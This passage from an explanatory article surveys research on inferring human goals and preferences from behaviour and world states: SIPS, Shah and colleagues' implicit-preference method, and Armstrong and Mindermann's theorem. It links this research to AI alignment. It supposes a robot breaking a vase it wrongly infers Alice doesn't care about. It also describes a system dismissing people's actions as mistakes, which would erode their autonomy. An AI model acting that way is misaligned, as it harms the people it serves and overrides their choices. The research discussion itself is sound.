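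The adapted version of Ramírez and Geffner's method was even better at naming the goal. On the flawed paths, it ranked the true goal first in 83% of the gem problems and all of the word problems, compared with 70% and 97% for SIPS. But after an agent wasted its key, it went back to rating all three gems equally likely, which people don't do. It also needed up to 30 times as much computation per step. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that accuracy figures can mislead because they don't show how a method's guesses develop along the way.

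Knowing how the agent plans doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In one Block Words test, the agent used such a crude estimate of its distance from the goal that it behaved almost at random. SIPS modelled the agent with the correct planner but ranked the true word first only 37% of the time.

In the test with real people, SIPS scored 79% on the gem problems and 73% on the word problems, with 75 paths per task. If the paths were independent, each figure would be uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. The true uncertainty is larger, because five people from one university supplied all the paths. The test still supports the claim that SIPS does far better than chance when people make the plans.

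The human data don't support the claim that SIPS can recognise a real person's goal from a failed attempt. The researchers recorded a path after the person had reached the goal, and people could abandon a puzzle they had made impossible. The researchers report 30 paths per person, the same as the number of problems each person received, so the data probably contain no permanent failures. The evidence about failed plans comes from artificial agents.

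The researchers could calculate all these percentages because they had assigned the goals themselves. Outside the laboratory, there is usually no record of what a person's goal is. A household robot can ask what someone wants, but the answer may be vague or mistaken. It can also wait to see what the person ends up with, but people often end up with things they didn't want.

### Preferences for a robot to act on

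Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, also reason from a single state, but with the second aim. In their example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door but forgets to tell it not to break the vase on the way. The vase is intact even though Alice has been walking around the room for some time, so the robot infers that she has been avoiding the vase.

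The mathematics closely resembles the snapshot model's. For each set of preferences θ that Alice might have, the method assumes she is a Boltzmann agent and adds up the probabilities of all the past paths that could have led to the present state. It then looks for the θ that makes this state most probable. The robot adds these preferences to its instructions, using a weight to balance the two, and plans accordingly. Shah and colleagues judge the method by how well the robot serves Alice's true preferences, and they use no human observers.

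The robot can pass this test even if it is wrong about what Alice wants. In one scene, a toy train is running and one of two batteries is missing. The method infers that Alice wants the train to run and also that she dislikes batteries, because either preference would explain the missing battery. The second inference is wrong but harmless, since the robot still puts the other battery in the train, as Alice would wish. A person asked about Alice's goals would probably not mention a dislike of batteries, so the method could score poorly on agreement with people and still be useful.

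The robot can also fail where a person wouldn't. If the vase stands far from any route Alice would have taken, the fact that it is intact is no evidence that she cares about it, so the robot breaks it. Most people would leave the vase alone because they know people generally don't want their vases broken. When the robot is unsure where Alice started, it considers more routes, including some past the vase, and leaves it intact.

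The method also has to assume how long Alice has been active. Two apples in a basket suggest she likes picking apples if she has been active for only a few moments, but not if she has been active for 100 time steps. Chandra and colleagues removed this assumption from their snapshot model by allowing for pasts of any length. A follow-up to the 2019 method, *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), extended it to simulated robots with continuous movement, but concluded that the state of the environment can't completely replace other information about what people want.

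### Why behaviour alone isn't enough

All these methods assume something about how the agent plans. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that they have to. They describe a person by a reward function R, which says what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour. The observer sees only the behaviour, π, and looks for a pair that fits:

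p(R) = π

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner could ignore the reward function and always produce the same behaviour. Someone who walks to the blue gem may want it and plan well, may want nothing and walk there by reflex, or may want to avoid it and plan so badly that they always do the opposite of what they should.

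Suppose the agent in the corridor is equally likely to want gem B or to want to avoid it, and β is 1. An ordinary agent that wants B steps towards it with probability 0.88. So does an agent that wants to avoid B but gets everything backwards. If the observer thinks that 10% of agents are backwards, then by Bayes' rule one step towards B raises the probability that the agent wants it from 50% to 80%. After a hundred such steps, the probability is still only 90%, because every step fits an ordinary agent that wants B and a backwards agent that wants to avoid it equally well. If the observer thinks that half of all agents are backwards, the probability stays at 50% however many steps it sees.

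The two explanations predict the same behaviour everywhere, so observers can't tell which is right by watching the agent in another situation, for instance after someone has moved the gems. Observers can often settle other ambiguities this way.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that "wants to avoid B and plans backwards" is barely more complex than "wants B and plans well", at least if complexity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Turning one into the other takes two minus signs. The reflex explanation is close to the simplest of all. They also argue, without a proof, that the explanation people would find sensible is more complex than these, because it has to specify every human bias and its strength.

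The theorem shows that what an agent wants can't be inferred from its behaviour without assumptions about how it plans. Every working system makes such assumptions, but watching more behaviour can't show whether they are right. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) restates the result and suggests collecting behaviour on tasks where the researchers already know what people want, so that a system can learn how wants lead to actions. The gem and word problems that five people solved for Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are tasks of this kind. But what a system learns from them will apply elsewhere only if people plan in roughly the same way in the rest of their lives. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) relaxes another common assumption, that a person's way of acting stays fixed, by allowing for people who are still learning.

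### Can human judgements supply the missing assumptions?

People often agree when they judge each other's wants and mistakes. If they see an agent walk to the blue gem, they conclude that it wants the gem, not that it hates blue gems and acts against its own wants. The theorem applies to human observers too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour and which wants are likely.

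If that is right, experiments on goal inference are useful beyond psychology, because a model that matches people's judgements may have captured some of these shared assumptions, such as that people look only a limited way ahead. The best argument for relying on these assumptions is that people are the best available judges of other people. They know from experience what it is like to forget a key, and they help each other every day, which would be hard if their judgements were usually wrong.

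However, observers can all share the same bias, as the viewers of the light box did. A model can also be more accurate than people. The assistant CLIPS, for example, gave the true gem a higher probability on average than they did.

Observers also disagree about what is reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument. People's accounts of their own values can also depend on the order of the questions, so asking them isn't enough to establish what they value.

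Finally, the goal that observers name in these puzzles is very different from a value. A participant told to fetch the blue gem pursues it because that is the task, and would pursue the red one if the instructions changed. A model that identifies the gem perfectly has learned nothing about why the person is playing. Many stated goals are similar, since someone who says they want to finish a report tonight may care more about keeping their job or getting some sleep.

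Human judgements are therefore a good source of assumptions that nearly everyone shares, and these are enough to rule out the backwards planner. But they help much less when observers disagree about whether an action is a mistake or a preference. If someone keeps putting off a visit to the doctor, one observer will see weak will and another a sensible choice, and averaging their answers won't show who is right.

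### Failure and desire

One reason Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give for their work is AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on what people really want. They argue that powerful systems will need to understand how people fall short of their goals, and "not take that as evidence that those goals were never desired". A Boltzmann model came close to this error in one of Alanqary and colleagues' animations. It lowered the probability that the agent wanted the red gem just as the agent wasted its key trying to reach that gem.

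They list several gaps that such a system would have to understand: between goals and intentions, intentions and actions, beliefs and conclusions, and ideals and practices. Their experiments cover at most the first two, in agents that plan too briefly. The gap between ideals and practices is the hardest to test, because an experimenter can't assign a person an ideal and then check the system's answer against it.

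A system that allows for mistakes may treat too many actions as mistakes. If it can dismiss any action this way, it can keep the same estimate of what someone wants whatever they do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that even helpful uses could reduce people's autonomy, and ask designers to make sure people consent to the help.
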